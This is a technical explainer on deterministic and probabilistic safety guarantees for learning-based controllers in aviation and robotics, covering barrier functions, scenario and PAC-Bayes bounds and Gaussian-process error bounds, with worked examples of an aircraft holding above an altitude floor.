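# Deterministic and probabilistic safety guarantees for learning-based control in aviation and other safety-critical systems

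## What does it mean to guarantee that a learned controller is safe?

A safety guarantee for learning-based control is a claim, backed by proof or statistics, that a machine will stay out of harmful states while software learned from data controls it. A controller is the part of the machine that turns measurements into commands. An autopilot, for example, takes in height and speed and moves the control surfaces. Engineers have traditionally used physics to work out the rule that a controller follows. In a learned controller, an algorithm fits all or part of that rule to data. This is attractive when the physics is hard to write down, as with gusts around a small drone or a payload of unknown mass.

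Early demonstrations of learned control mostly avoided the safety problem. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a helicopter that a trained pilot could take over at any time, a car sliding around an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor inside a safety net. None of these arrangements carries over to an airliner, so anyone who wants to use a learned controller there has to state in advance what the aircraft will not do, and on what grounds. The definitions matter because those grounds can only be the assumptions and structure that somebody put into the mathematical statement of the problem, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics*.

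### State, command, wind and floor

The state of a system, written x, is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, complete enough that its later motion depends only on what acts on it next. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested safety software on a modified F-16 and used a state of eight numbers: three attitude angles, position north and east, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the g-force on the pilot). The control input u is what the controller may choose. On that jet it was a commanded roll rate and a commanded load factor. The disturbance d is any influence that the controller does not choose. Together they give the equation of motion

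dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d

where f describes how the system moves when left alone and g how strongly the commands act on it. Wind belongs in d, and so does the error of the model itself. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, use the same equation for small drones, with d standing for everything that the nominal model f(x) + g(x)u misses, and they allow it to change over time.

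Take an aircraft that must stay above a height floor in a vertical wind that nobody knows beforehand. Let z be its height above the floor in metres, u the climb rate that the controller commands, and d the vertical wind in metres per second, positive upwards. Then

dz/dt = u + d

This one-line model is enough to show what a guarantee is, but it is crude because a real aircraft cannot change its climb rate instantly. In the F-16 model, a command changes the load factor after a lag, the load factor turns the nose, and only then does the climb rate change.

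The safe set is the set of states that count as safe, written as all x with h(x) ≥ 0 for some function h. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Here h(z) = z, so safe means z ≥ 0. On the F-16, h was altitude minus 18,700 feet. In September 2024 a test pilot, as instructed, tried to fly the jet below that altitude, and the software kept it above.

A controller can achieve this only if it has enough control authority. Height changes continuously, so the aircraft can leave the safe set only by passing through z = 0. Fisac and colleagues use this fact to let a learning algorithm choose any command inside the set, while a safe command takes over at the boundary. Suppose the wind never exceeds 5 m/s in either direction. A controller that commands a climb of at least 5 m/s at z = 0 then keeps z ≥ 0 at all times. If the aircraft can climb at only 3 m/s, no controller,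 learned or otherwise, can guarantee this.

An aircraft in a steep dive one metre above the altitude floor is still inside the safe set, but its inertia will carry it out whatever anyone commands. Singletary and colleagues therefore work with a smaller set, the states from which a backup manoeuvre can still return the aircraft to safety without breaking a limit. Their method uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast h may fall as the aircraft nears the edge of the set.

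### "For every wind" and "with high probability"

Write D for the uncertainty set, the set of disturbances that the designer assumes to contain the true one; in the example D runs from −5 to +5 m/s. A worst-case guarantee for the aircraft then reads:

for every wind d(t) that stays in D, if z(0) ≥ 0 then z(t) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0

A probabilistic guarantee reads:

P[ z(t) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T ] ≥ 1 − ε

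"For every" is meant literally, as in a theorem. It includes a wind that changes direction at the worst possible moments, and Fisac and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the disturbance is an opponent trying to force the system out of the safe set. The guarantee doesn't require knowing how likely any particular wind is, but it covers only winds in D. If a downdraught of 7 m/s is outside D, an aircraft that climbs at 5 m/s at the altitude floor can sink through it at 2 m/s without contradicting the theorem.

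The probabilistic statement, by contrast, allows some failures and gives their rate, but it needs a distribution of winds, or at least samples from one. It can also be made where the worst-case statement cannot. If the strength of downdraughts follows a bell curve, no finite D contains them all, and for any aircraft, some gust will be too strong. *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (Cosner, 2025) makes the same distinction, using robust methods for bounded uncertainty and risk-based guarantees for unbounded disturbances.

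The choice between a deterministic and a probabilistic guarantee depends on how severe a failure would be. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), strict invariance suits cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as attitude limits in aerospace. It requires an accurate model and leads to conservatism, the performance lost because the controller guards against cases that do not occur.

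Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into those that the system is certain to meet, those that it meets with probability p, and those that the design only encourages, for instance by adding a penalty for violations to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. The last kind is weaker than the other two, though it is often called safety as well. A controller trained with a penalty for flying low may well fly high, but it is not guaranteed to.

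The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends heavily on the time span it covers. Brunke and colleagues define theirs for each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on controllers that learn by trial and error from a score, uses a stricter version that requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, an aircraft that is safe in each second with probability 0.999 has only a 0.37 probability of staying safe for a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, if the seconds are independent. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) warns more generally that because risk accumulates, a high probability of staying in the safe set from moment to moment may not ensure long-term safety.

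Worst-case guarantees also depend on assumptions. The F-16 model neglects wind, so in the notation above the uncertainty set behind its proof contains only d = 0. Singletary and colleagues write that their assurances depend on the model. In the flights, the real actuators were more complicated than the modelled ones, and the measured load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g. The altitude still held, which is good evidence about the aircraft, but the theorem did not cover that result.

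### Chance in the data and chance in the flight

When a controller is learned from data, the phrase "with probability at least 1 − ε" becomes ambiguous. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused uses of probability. Probability can describe the future run, where gusts arrive at random, or the data, which are a random sample that could have been different.

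Suppose a team records the vertical wind on 300 flights and designs the controller from the recordings. The flights may all have fallen in a calm month. The chance of being misled in this way is δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Even if the sample was a fair one, the next flight may still meet a rare gust, and ε is the limit on that. The full statement has one probability inside the other:

P_data( P_run( the aircraft stays safe ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

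The single-step guarantee in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) is that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the system is still in its safe set at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"; δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately".) In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), the starting state is random too, so the result holds with a certain confidence, for most starting states, with high probability over the disturbance. "99% safe" is ambiguous on its own, because the 99% could be the confidence, the proportion of starting states, or the probability over the disturbance.

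A small δ does not remove ε. Samari and colleagues note that the inner probability allows rare but critical violations, which are unacceptable in some applications.

A safety guarantee can combine a probabilistic bound learned from data with a deterministic analysis of the flight. Fisac and colleagues fit a statistical model to measured disturbances, use it to derive a bound that contains the true disturbance with a chosen probability, and then do a worst-case analysis against that bound. If the bound is correct, safety follows with certainty, so the guarantee is probabilistic only because the bound may be wrong.

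A guarantee based on recorded data need not be probabilistic. Suppose the wind depends only on height, and physics limits its change to 0.1 m/s per metre. The team measures it exactly, every 10 metres. Every height is then within 5 metres of a measurement, so the wind there is within 0.5 m/s of a known value, and the team can calculate D. The only remaining doubt is whether the 0.1 limit is correct. Samari and colleagues describe methods that cover the state space with samples and use a limit on the rate of change (a Lipschitz constant) to bound the values between them.

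### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers often call a worst-case guarantee deterministic because it contains no probabilities. The word has two other uses in safety work, and people can switch between the three meanings during an argument without anyone noticing.

In avionics, determinism describes how software runs, not how wind affects the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, defines it in the advisory circular *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome" from the preceding operations and data, repeatably and within a specific period of time. The concern is that programs on different cores of one chip compete for the same memory, so a safety-critical task sometimes finishes late.

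Nuclear engineers use "deterministic safety analysis" to mean listing possible accidents, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, and calculating under pessimistic assumptions whether a plant design would withstand each one. The equivalent for the aircraft would be a list of cases like "5 m/s downdraught, starting 50 metres above the floor, lasting 20 seconds". Passing every case is useful evidence of safety, but it covers only those cases, while the worst-case guarantee covers every wind history that stays within D.

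Whether a controller is deterministic software is a separate question from whether it has a worst-case safety guarantee. Suppose a neural network with frozen weights has learned from calm-weather recordings to turn height into a climb command, and outputs u = 2 m/s at the floor, z = 0. It is deterministic because it gives the same output every time, within the same few microseconds. But in a downdraught of 3 m/s, the aircraft sinks through the floor at 1 m/s. A controller that picks its climb rate at random between 5 and 8 m/s whenever it is at the floor is not deterministic software, yet it has a worst-case guarantee for every wind up to 5 m/s.

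The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* classes fixed implementations of AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", which is correct in the avionics sense of repeatable behavior. It also acknowledges that engineers cannot trace a network's thousands of weights back to the system's requirements. Repeatable behavior lets engineers reproduce a test result, but it isn't enough to predict what the network will output for a state that nobody tested. Fisac and colleagues cite evidence that small differences between training and operating conditions can disrupt neural-network controllers.

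### Learning before the flight and learning during it

Offline learning uses stored data and takes place before the system operates. Typically, engineers record episodes, which are complete trial runs, then train on them and freeze the controller. Online learning changes the model or the controller while the system operates. The FAA makes the same distinction but uses the terms "learned" and "learning" AI, partly because "on-line" might suggest an internet connection.

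Many systems learn both offline and in flight. Pan and colleagues discuss Neural-Fly, a drone controller that adapts to strong wind in flight, but only after an offline phase with about 12 minutes of flight data. Their own method needs no offline phase. On a 38-gram quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind, it retrained its disturbance model twice a second, updated its error bound ten times a second and issued commands a hundred times a second.

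Whether a controller learns offline or online does not determine whether its guarantee is probabilistic or worst-case. Pan and colleagues learn online, and their guarantee is probabilistic. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, 2022) also gives a probabilistic guarantee, that the safe set is forward invariant "with high probability". In robust control, an older branch of the field, the designer picks one fixed controller for all disturbances within a bound and gets a worst-case guarantee. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a learning algorithm chooses only among control laws that each keep the set invariant, so safety holds during its trials as well as after them. For the aircraft, these would be controllers that all command at least 5 m/s at the floor and differ only higher up.

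Probabilistic guarantees are usually given for fixed controllers, and deterministic ones for controllers that keep learning, because statistics from recorded episodes apply to the next flight only if that flight resembles those episodes. The resemblance depends partly on the controller. A fixed controller introduces no differences itself, although other conditions may change. A controller that keeps learning soon behaves differently from how it did in the recordings, which gives its designers a motive to look for an argument that holds whatever the algorithm learns. Alternatively, they can adjust the statistics. Pan and colleagues give recent measurements more weight than old ones, but their result requires assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance and the flight path vary.

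## What do probabilistic bounds from recorded episodes promise?

A team that wants a statistical guarantee for a learned controller usually records episodes, fits a model or a policy (a rule that turns measurements into commands), freezes the result, derives a bound from data, and deploys. The bound applies only to the frozen controller. If the team retrains because it dislikes the bound and then computes a new one from the same recordings, it has used those recordings both to choose the controller and to judge it, and the simplest formulas no longer hold. Several of the methods below address this problem, because flights are expensive and teams are reluctant to set half of them aside for testing.

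### The strongest of 299 downdraughts

In the simplest case, the team learns a single number, the strength of downdraught the controller should guard against to keep the aircraft above its floor. The team records the strongest downdraught on each of N flights and takes the largest as its design value.

To see how often later flights will exceed that value, let q be the strength that a share ε of all flights exceeds. The design value is too low, in the sense that more than a share ε of future flights will exceed it, only if every one of the N recorded flights stayed below q. One flight does so with probability 1 − ε, and N independent flights do so with probability (1 − ε)^N. The confidence that at most a share ε of future flights exceeds the design value is therefore

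1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.01, the smallest number of flights that gives 95% confidence is 299. The bound does not depend on the shape of the wind distribution, so it holds for a bell curve and for a distribution with far more extreme gusts. Statisticians call such a bound distribution-free.

Reducing ε requires many more flights than raising the confidence does. At 95% confidence and ε = 1%, the bound requires 299 flights. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases that to 688, while reducing ε to 0.1% increases it to 2,995. The bound also does not limit how far a flight can exceed the design value. If the design value is 5 m/s, the one flight in a hundred that exceeds it may meet 5.1 m/s or 15 m/s.

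### Designs with several variables

Most designs require choosing more than one number. Suppose downdraughts weaken near the ground, and the team wants to describe them with a straight line a + bz, where z is the height above the floor. It chooses a and b so that the line lies on or above every recorded downdraught at every height, and is as low as possible on average. Typically the line touches the recordings from two flights, and the team could delete the others and get the same line.

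The scenario approach, which treats each recorded episode as one constraint on the design, generalises the counting argument to such cases. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, settled how many episodes it takes. For d design variables, the probability that the finished design fails on more than a share ε of new episodes is at most

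Σ (from j = 0 to d − 1) of C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N − j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j episodes out of N. This is the probability of fewer than d failures in N tries when each try fails with probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. At 95% confidence and ε = 1%, two variables need 473 flights and ten need about 1,570.

According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), the method requires only convexity, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable designs must also be acceptable. The straight line meets this condition, but neural networks do not, because averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one.

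Newer versions of the theory don't require convexity. Instead, they count how many episodes determined the design after it is finished. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) calls this count the complexity and computes the risk bound from it, without separate test flights. The added flexibility makes the bound looser. If only one of 299 flights determines the design, the new formula gives a bound of about 2.3% at 95% confidence, while the older formula gives 1% if the team knew in advance that there was only one variable. The design procedure must also leave the design unchanged when given an extra episode that the design already handles. The straight line meets this condition, but ordinary neural-network training generally doesn't, since each extra episode shifts the weights a little.

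The new result in that paper covers properties the designer did not originally require. A team might fit its controller to stay above the floor and then want to know how often it also keeps a margin of 20 metres. Carè and colleagues bound the risk of breaking that margin from the same recordings, essentially by adding the episodes that violate it to the count. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) handles several criteria at once, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the approach to controllers that plan ahead using recorded data.

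### The chance that the next flight is the worst

A second way to use the 299 recorded flights gives a smaller number. If nothing distinguishes the recorded flights and the next one except their order, each of the 300 is equally likely to contain the strongest downdraught. The chance that the next flight has a stronger downdraught than any recorded flight is therefore 1/300, or 1/(N + 1) for N recorded flights.

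This 0.33% is consistent with the earlier 1% because it is an average over all the sets of recordings that the team might have made. For most sets, the true share of exceedances is well below 1%, and for the unlucky 5% it is above 1%. The 1/300 figure combines that share and the confidence level in one average, so a team that quotes it can't say how likely its own recordings are to be among that 5%.

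Conformal prediction applies this ranking argument to the errors of a learned model. Suppose a frozen neural network predicts the vertical wind from the height. The team flies 299 calibration flights, records the network's largest error on each, and puts a band around every later prediction that extends above and below it by the largest of these 299 errors. On the next flight, the wind leaves the band with probability at most 1/300. With N calibration flights, using the k-th largest error instead narrows the band but raises the bound to k/(N + 1). A less accurate network gets a wider band with the same guarantee. The calibration flights must be separate from the training flights, because a network usually fits the flights it was trained on better than new ones.

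The scenario approach can also bound the average risk. In do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024), *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions and scenario model predictive control*, four simulated drones swap places without colliding, and the controller replans at every time step against a batch of sampled disturbances. With m samples and ρ effective design variables, the expected share of unsafe steps is at most ρ/(m + 1). Here ρ was 6, so 119 samples were enough for a limit of 5%. The theorem assumes linear dynamics, convex constraints and a planning problem that always has a solution. The last assumption is hard to ensure, as acknowledged in the paper.

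### New routes and new seasons

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the flights, including the future one, would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent flights under the same conditions are exchangeable. The formula with (1 − ε)^N requires independence, which is a stronger condition.

Flights that share the same weather are not independent. Suppose the team makes 300 flights over 30 days, ten a day, and the wind is practically the same throughout each day. The team then has only 30 independent observations, and its confidence in the 1% limit is 26% instead of 95%.

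A change of route or season is a more serious problem. Suppose the recordings come from summer flights over flat country and the design value is 5 m/s. In winter, the airline opens a route over a ridge where conditions exceed that value on a fifth of flights. The original statement still holds for summer flights over flat country, but it doesn't apply to the new route. Recording another thousand summer flights would make it more precise but wouldn't extend it to the ridge. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change distribution shift.

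The learned controller can cause a shift even if the air has not changed. Suppose human pilots made the recordings and kept well clear of the floor, while the new controller flies lower to save fuel. It will then meet low-level turbulence that the pilots avoided.

A team can check afterwards whether conditions have shifted. If they had stayed the same, the chance that at least one of the first ten winter flights would exceed the maximum from 299 summer flights is 10/309, about 3%. An early exceedance is therefore a strong hint that something has changed, but the team sees it only after an aircraft has flown in the wind.

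### Gaussian-process error bounds

So far the bounds have treated a flight as a single outcome. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at every point and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. For the aircraft, let x be the height and f(x) the vertical wind there, which for now depends only on height. The usual guarantee reads

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

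where μ(x) is the model's prediction, σ(x) its standard deviation, β a multiplier, and δ the probability that noise in the measurements has misled the model. Both μ and σ come from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that the designer picks to express how closely the winds at heights x and x′ go together:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the measured winds, K holds the kernel values for every pair of measured heights, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured height, ρ² is the variance of the measurement noise, I is the identity matrix, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

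To apply the formulas to a single measurement, suppose the aircraft measures −3 m/s at 100 metres, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel is a bell curve with height 1 and a width of 20 metres. At 100 metres the model predicts −2.7 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3. At 120 metres it predicts −1.7 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.8. At 200 metres the measurement has no influence, so the prediction returns to its starting value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

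The multiplier β turns σ into a guarantee. One widely used form is

β = b + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where b is an assumed limit on how rough f can be, R is the scale of the noise, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about f. The square root of the logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. The probability that a bell-shaped error exceeds β standard deviations is at most 2·exp(−β²/2), and setting this equal to δ and solving gives β = √(2 ln(2/δ)).

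Choosing a tiny δ therefore widens the error band relatively little. With b = 2, R = 0.5 and γ = 5, β is 4.1 for δ = 0.05 and 5.7 for δ = 10⁻⁹. (Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is also written as 10⁻⁹, but δ is not a rate per hour.) The stated chance of error is fifty million times smaller, while the error band is only 37% wider. Doubling b from 2 to 4 raises β to 6.1 even at δ = 0.05. If a team sets b to 2 when it should be 4, the band it computes for δ = 10⁻⁹ is still narrower than the one it needs for δ = 0.05.

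Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, show how much depends on b. They assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit, and then use an error bound with no δ in it:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √( b² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + p ) · σ(x)

where p is the number of measurements and ρ now serves as the noise limit as well. Once the noise has a hard limit, the probability disappears and the guarantee is a worst-case one that holds if b is right. (They also update the model during operation, which belongs to the later question of whether a controller can learn in flight and keep a worst-case guarantee.)

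The bound b limits the norm of f, which grows when f changes more sharply than expected under the kernel. The assumption of a known limit is standard, as Gutierrez and Hoagg say, but measurements cannot show that b is large enough. Suppose the aircraft has measured the wind every 10 metres and found a gentle slope. A wind profile with a three-metre layer of violent shear between the measurements at 40 and 50 metres would fit those data perfectly and have a very large norm. Measurements can only show that b is too small, when even the smoothest curve that fits them has a norm above b. The value of b therefore has to come from physics or judgement.

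### Learning from one episode to the next

Robotics teams often learn in rounds instead of collecting all their data first. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) is an early and much-followed example. It used a Segway, which falls over if the controller does nothing. A control barrier function limits how fast h may fall, and to obey that limit the controller needs a model that predicts how fast h will change. If the prediction is wrong, the Segway can leave its safe set.

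They learned only the error in the rate of change of h, instead of a full model of the machine. That rate is a single number however many variables the state has. In each round they ran an episode, added its data to the earlier data, fitted neural networks to the error, and updated the controller. In simulation, the true mass and electrical parameters differed from the model by up to 15%. The controller without learning let h fall below zero twice, while the learned one kept it above zero after ten episodes. On the real Segway, they trained on three episodes recorded with the original controller and again saw a clear improvement over a run in which the original controller had violated its limit on pitch rate.

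The theorem in that paper covers a controller with an accurate model. The paper gives no bound on the learned controller's probability of failure, and no confidence level. Taylor and colleagues say that their data break the independence assumption of ordinary supervised learning, since each state in an episode depends on the one before. In practice, they respond by learning in rounds, which gathers data from the states the new controller actually reaches. They also blended the new controller with the old one in simulation, using weights they chose by hand.

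In a companion paper, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) prove that if the error in the predicted rate of change of h never exceeds a limit e, the system stays inside a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. This larger set shrinks towards the original as e shrinks.

For the aircraft, h is the height z. Suppose the controller allows a predicted sink rate of at most 0.1z metres per second, so that the permitted sink rate falls to zero at the floor, and the learned wind model is never wrong by more than e = 0.5 m/s. Then

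dz/dt ≥ −0.1z − 0.5

and z can never fall below −5 metres, because at that height the right-hand side is zero. The team can raise the floor in the software by 5 metres and keep the real one safe.

This worst-case guarantee depends entirely on e. In the Segway experiments, Taylor and colleagues calculated the largest error from the recorded run after it ended. This shows that learning reduced the error, but it gives a lower limit on h only for that completed trajectory. They leave better ways of obtaining e from data to future work. One way, based on the counting argument, is to freeze the wind model and the controller, fly 299 new flights with them, and use the largest error as e. This would give 95% confidence that, on at least 99% of similar flights, a deterministic theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays above the real floor.

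*Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a generative network that learns the whole distribution of the error instead of a single best guess. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues trained it on 20 simulated drone descents, each starting one metre above the ground and lasting two seconds, with random disturbances that grew near the ground. They then froze the network and ran each of several controllers 100 times. A standard barrier controller with no learning left the safe set in 56% of runs. A controller whose network had learned only the average disturbance left it in 69%, apparently because the network had fitted the noise. The controller that used the full learned distribution left it in 11%.

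A theorem on random dynamics, discussed in the section on failed assumptions, guaranteed that the chance of leaving the safe set within two seconds was at most 82%. That bound is too loose to give much assurance of safety. Cosner and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to disturbances being small for most of the flight, which the theorem does not take into account. The theorem also assumes that the mean and spread of the disturbance are known, so the 82% includes no allowance for errors in the learned network.

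### PAC-Bayes bounds for whole policies

PAC-Bayes theory deals with the case in which the same episodes both train a policy and certify it. The "PAC" is the "probably approximately correct" of the previous section. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, brought the theory to robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensors. Before seeing any data, the designer spreads probability over the possible policies, which gives a prior P₀. After training on N example environments, the designer has a new distribution P, and in each new environment the robot draws a policy from P at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

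C(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

C(P) is the expected cost in new environments, and C_train(P) is the average cost in the training environments. If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without one, both are collision rates. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies, P, from the prior, P₀. A larger divergence loosens the bound, to account for using the training data to select policies. If the designer starts with 100 equally likely policies and ends up certain of one, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6.

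When a policy has no collisions in 1,000 training environments, the bound on its collision rate at 99% confidence depends on whether those environments were used to choose it. For a policy fixed in advance, the counting formula gives a bound of 0.46%. For one chosen from 100 candidates using the same environments, a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes inequality gives 1.3%.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a distribution over 100 simple obstacle-avoidance policies in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed, with 99% confidence, a success rate of at least 88.6% in new environments. In the hardware test, a 75-gram drone flew at 2 m/s for five seconds among cylindrical obstacles in a netted area and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

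The theorem applies to environments from the same source as the training environments, which came from a simulator. It does not cover whether the real net and drone behave like the simulated ones. The 20 trials are the only evidence on whether they do, and the drone's depth sensor in those trials was simulated using a motion-capture system. The 18 successes are consistent with a true success rate of 88.6%, but also with any rate from about 68% to 99%.

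A purely simulated test with a ground robot showed how tight the bound was. With 100 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 17.8%, while the true rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000, the bound was 9.6% and the true rate was 8.3%. The bound held in both cases and was fairly tight with enough data. The guaranteed rate was still high in this example because the policies did collide nearly that often.

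The same paper is one of the few to treat distribution shift directly. If the new environments differ from the training ones by at most a stated amount, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a larger bound still holds. In the test, the obstacles' radius was on average 0.11 metres larger at deployment than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, while the true rate was about 92%. Without a shift, the ordinary bound had guaranteed 93%. The researchers could calculate the size of the shift because they had written both distributions. An airline that opens a route over a ridge would have to guess it, and the guarantee would depend on that guess as the Gaussian process guarantee depends on b.

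Later papers extend the method to policies that are harder to certify. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) certified neural networks that steer a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot using depth images. It used part of the training data to find a good prior, since a poor one can make the bound useless, and guaranteed success in 75–80% of environments on average. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies the approach to reinforcement learning.

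In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025), the network's structure ensures stability for any weights, and the statistical bound covers only the expected cost. This suits safety-critical systems better, because an unlucky data set can lead to poor performance without making the system unstable.

*PAC-DP* (2026) applies the theory to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It reports higher success rates than standard diffusion policies on manipulation tasks, especially with little data, and includes a test on a real robot arm. Its bound is on the training loss, which measures how well the network imitates demonstrations. A small imitation error makes a collision less likely, but the bound does not limit the probability of a collision.

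These bounds still depend on where the data came from. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review and tutorial, likewise states that whether a PAC-Bayes guarantee in robot learning is meaningful depends on the statistical properties of the process that generated the data.

### From episodes to hours, and to a single flight

Aviation measures failures per flight hour, so a per-episode bound has to be converted to an hourly rate. If an episode lasts T hours and fails with probability at most ε, the equivalent constant failure rate is at most −ln(1 − ε)/T, which is close to ε/T when ε is small. For the 299 flights, with ε = 1% and flights of two hours, the bound is about 0.005 per hour, or one exceedance in 200 hours. That is about five million times the one-in-a-billion target. A later section discusses whether any amount of testing could close this gap.

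A bound on failures per episode can translate into a high hourly failure rate when episodes are short. The obstacle-avoiding drone had a guaranteed failure rate of at most 11.4% per five-second flight. If failures occurred at a constant rate, that limit would correspond to about 87 per hour of flight. The experiment was not designed to support an hourly figure, but the calculation shows that "88.6% success" means little without the episode length.

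The hourly figure also doesn't show which part of the flight is risky. A downdraught above the design value matters near the floor but hardly at all in cruise. If the team lengthens its flights from two hours to ten by adding cruise, the rate per hour falls to a fifth, although each approach is as dangerous as before. An exceedance means that the wind has left the range for which the controller was designed, which need not cause an accident because the aircraft may still have enough height to recover.

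The bound limits the share of failures among all flights of the kind recorded, but the risk on a single flight can be much higher because the failures may all fall in one recognisable group. Suppose 1% of flights meet a thunderstorm, all of them exceed the design value, and no other flight does. A limit of 1% is then correct, but it understates the risk for a flight whose captain can see the storm on the radar.

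The team could compute a separate bound for thunderstorm flights, but only from recordings of such flights. If 6 of the 299 flights met a storm, the team could be only about 6% confident (1 − 0.99⁶) that at most 1% of storm flights would meet a stronger downdraught than the strongest among those six. To reach 95% confidence, it would need recordings of 299 flights through thunderstorms.

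## How does a worst-case guarantee keep a system inside its safe set?

A worst-case guarantee needs a control rule that keeps the aircraft above its floor in every wind within the assumed limit. Such a rule is based on a theorem from the 1940s about the edge of the safe set.

### The edge of the safe set

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a system stays inside a set. In the form that control engineers use today, his theorem covers a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x) and a safe set h(x) ≥ 0. The set is forward invariant if and only if

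dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0

A system that moves continuously can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge, and it cannot cross if h never decreases there. For the aircraft, h is the height z above the floor, so the aircraft must not sink at z = 0. Mathematicians have rediscovered the theorem several times since, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019).

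The theorem has two technical conditions, and its result can be wrong if either is ignored. First, h must have a non-zero slope at the edge. The function h = z³ describes the same safe set as h = z, but its rate of change is 3z² dz/dt, which is zero at the floor however fast the aircraft is sinking. Second, the motion must not change too abruptly with the state. If dz/dt = −√|z|, an aircraft at z = 0 can stay there forever, but it can also follow z = −t²/4 and sink. Nagumo's basic theorem guarantees only that one possible motion stays inside. His paper also has a version in which every motion stays inside, provided f is Lipschitz continuous near the edge (translated from German in Menner and Lavretsky, 2024, *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*).

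A controller has to choose its command without knowing the wind, so Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use a version of the condition that includes commands and disturbances. At every state on the edge of the safe set, there must be a single available command that keeps h from falling in every wind within the limit.

### From the edge to the interior

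Nagumo's condition is a poor control rule by itself. It restricts the aircraft only at exactly z = 0, so it allows a sink rate of 50 m/s at a height of one metre. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would solve that problem, but the aircraft could then never descend. A control barrier function uses a condition between these extremes:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

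To see why this keeps h ≥ 0, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt ( e^(αt) h ) = e^(αt) ( dh/dt + αh ) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative if h(0) isn't. With no wind, an aircraft that starts at 100 metres and always descends as fast as the rule allows approaches the floor but never reaches it. If α = 0.1 per second, the aircraft is at 37 metres after 10 seconds and at 5 metres after 30.

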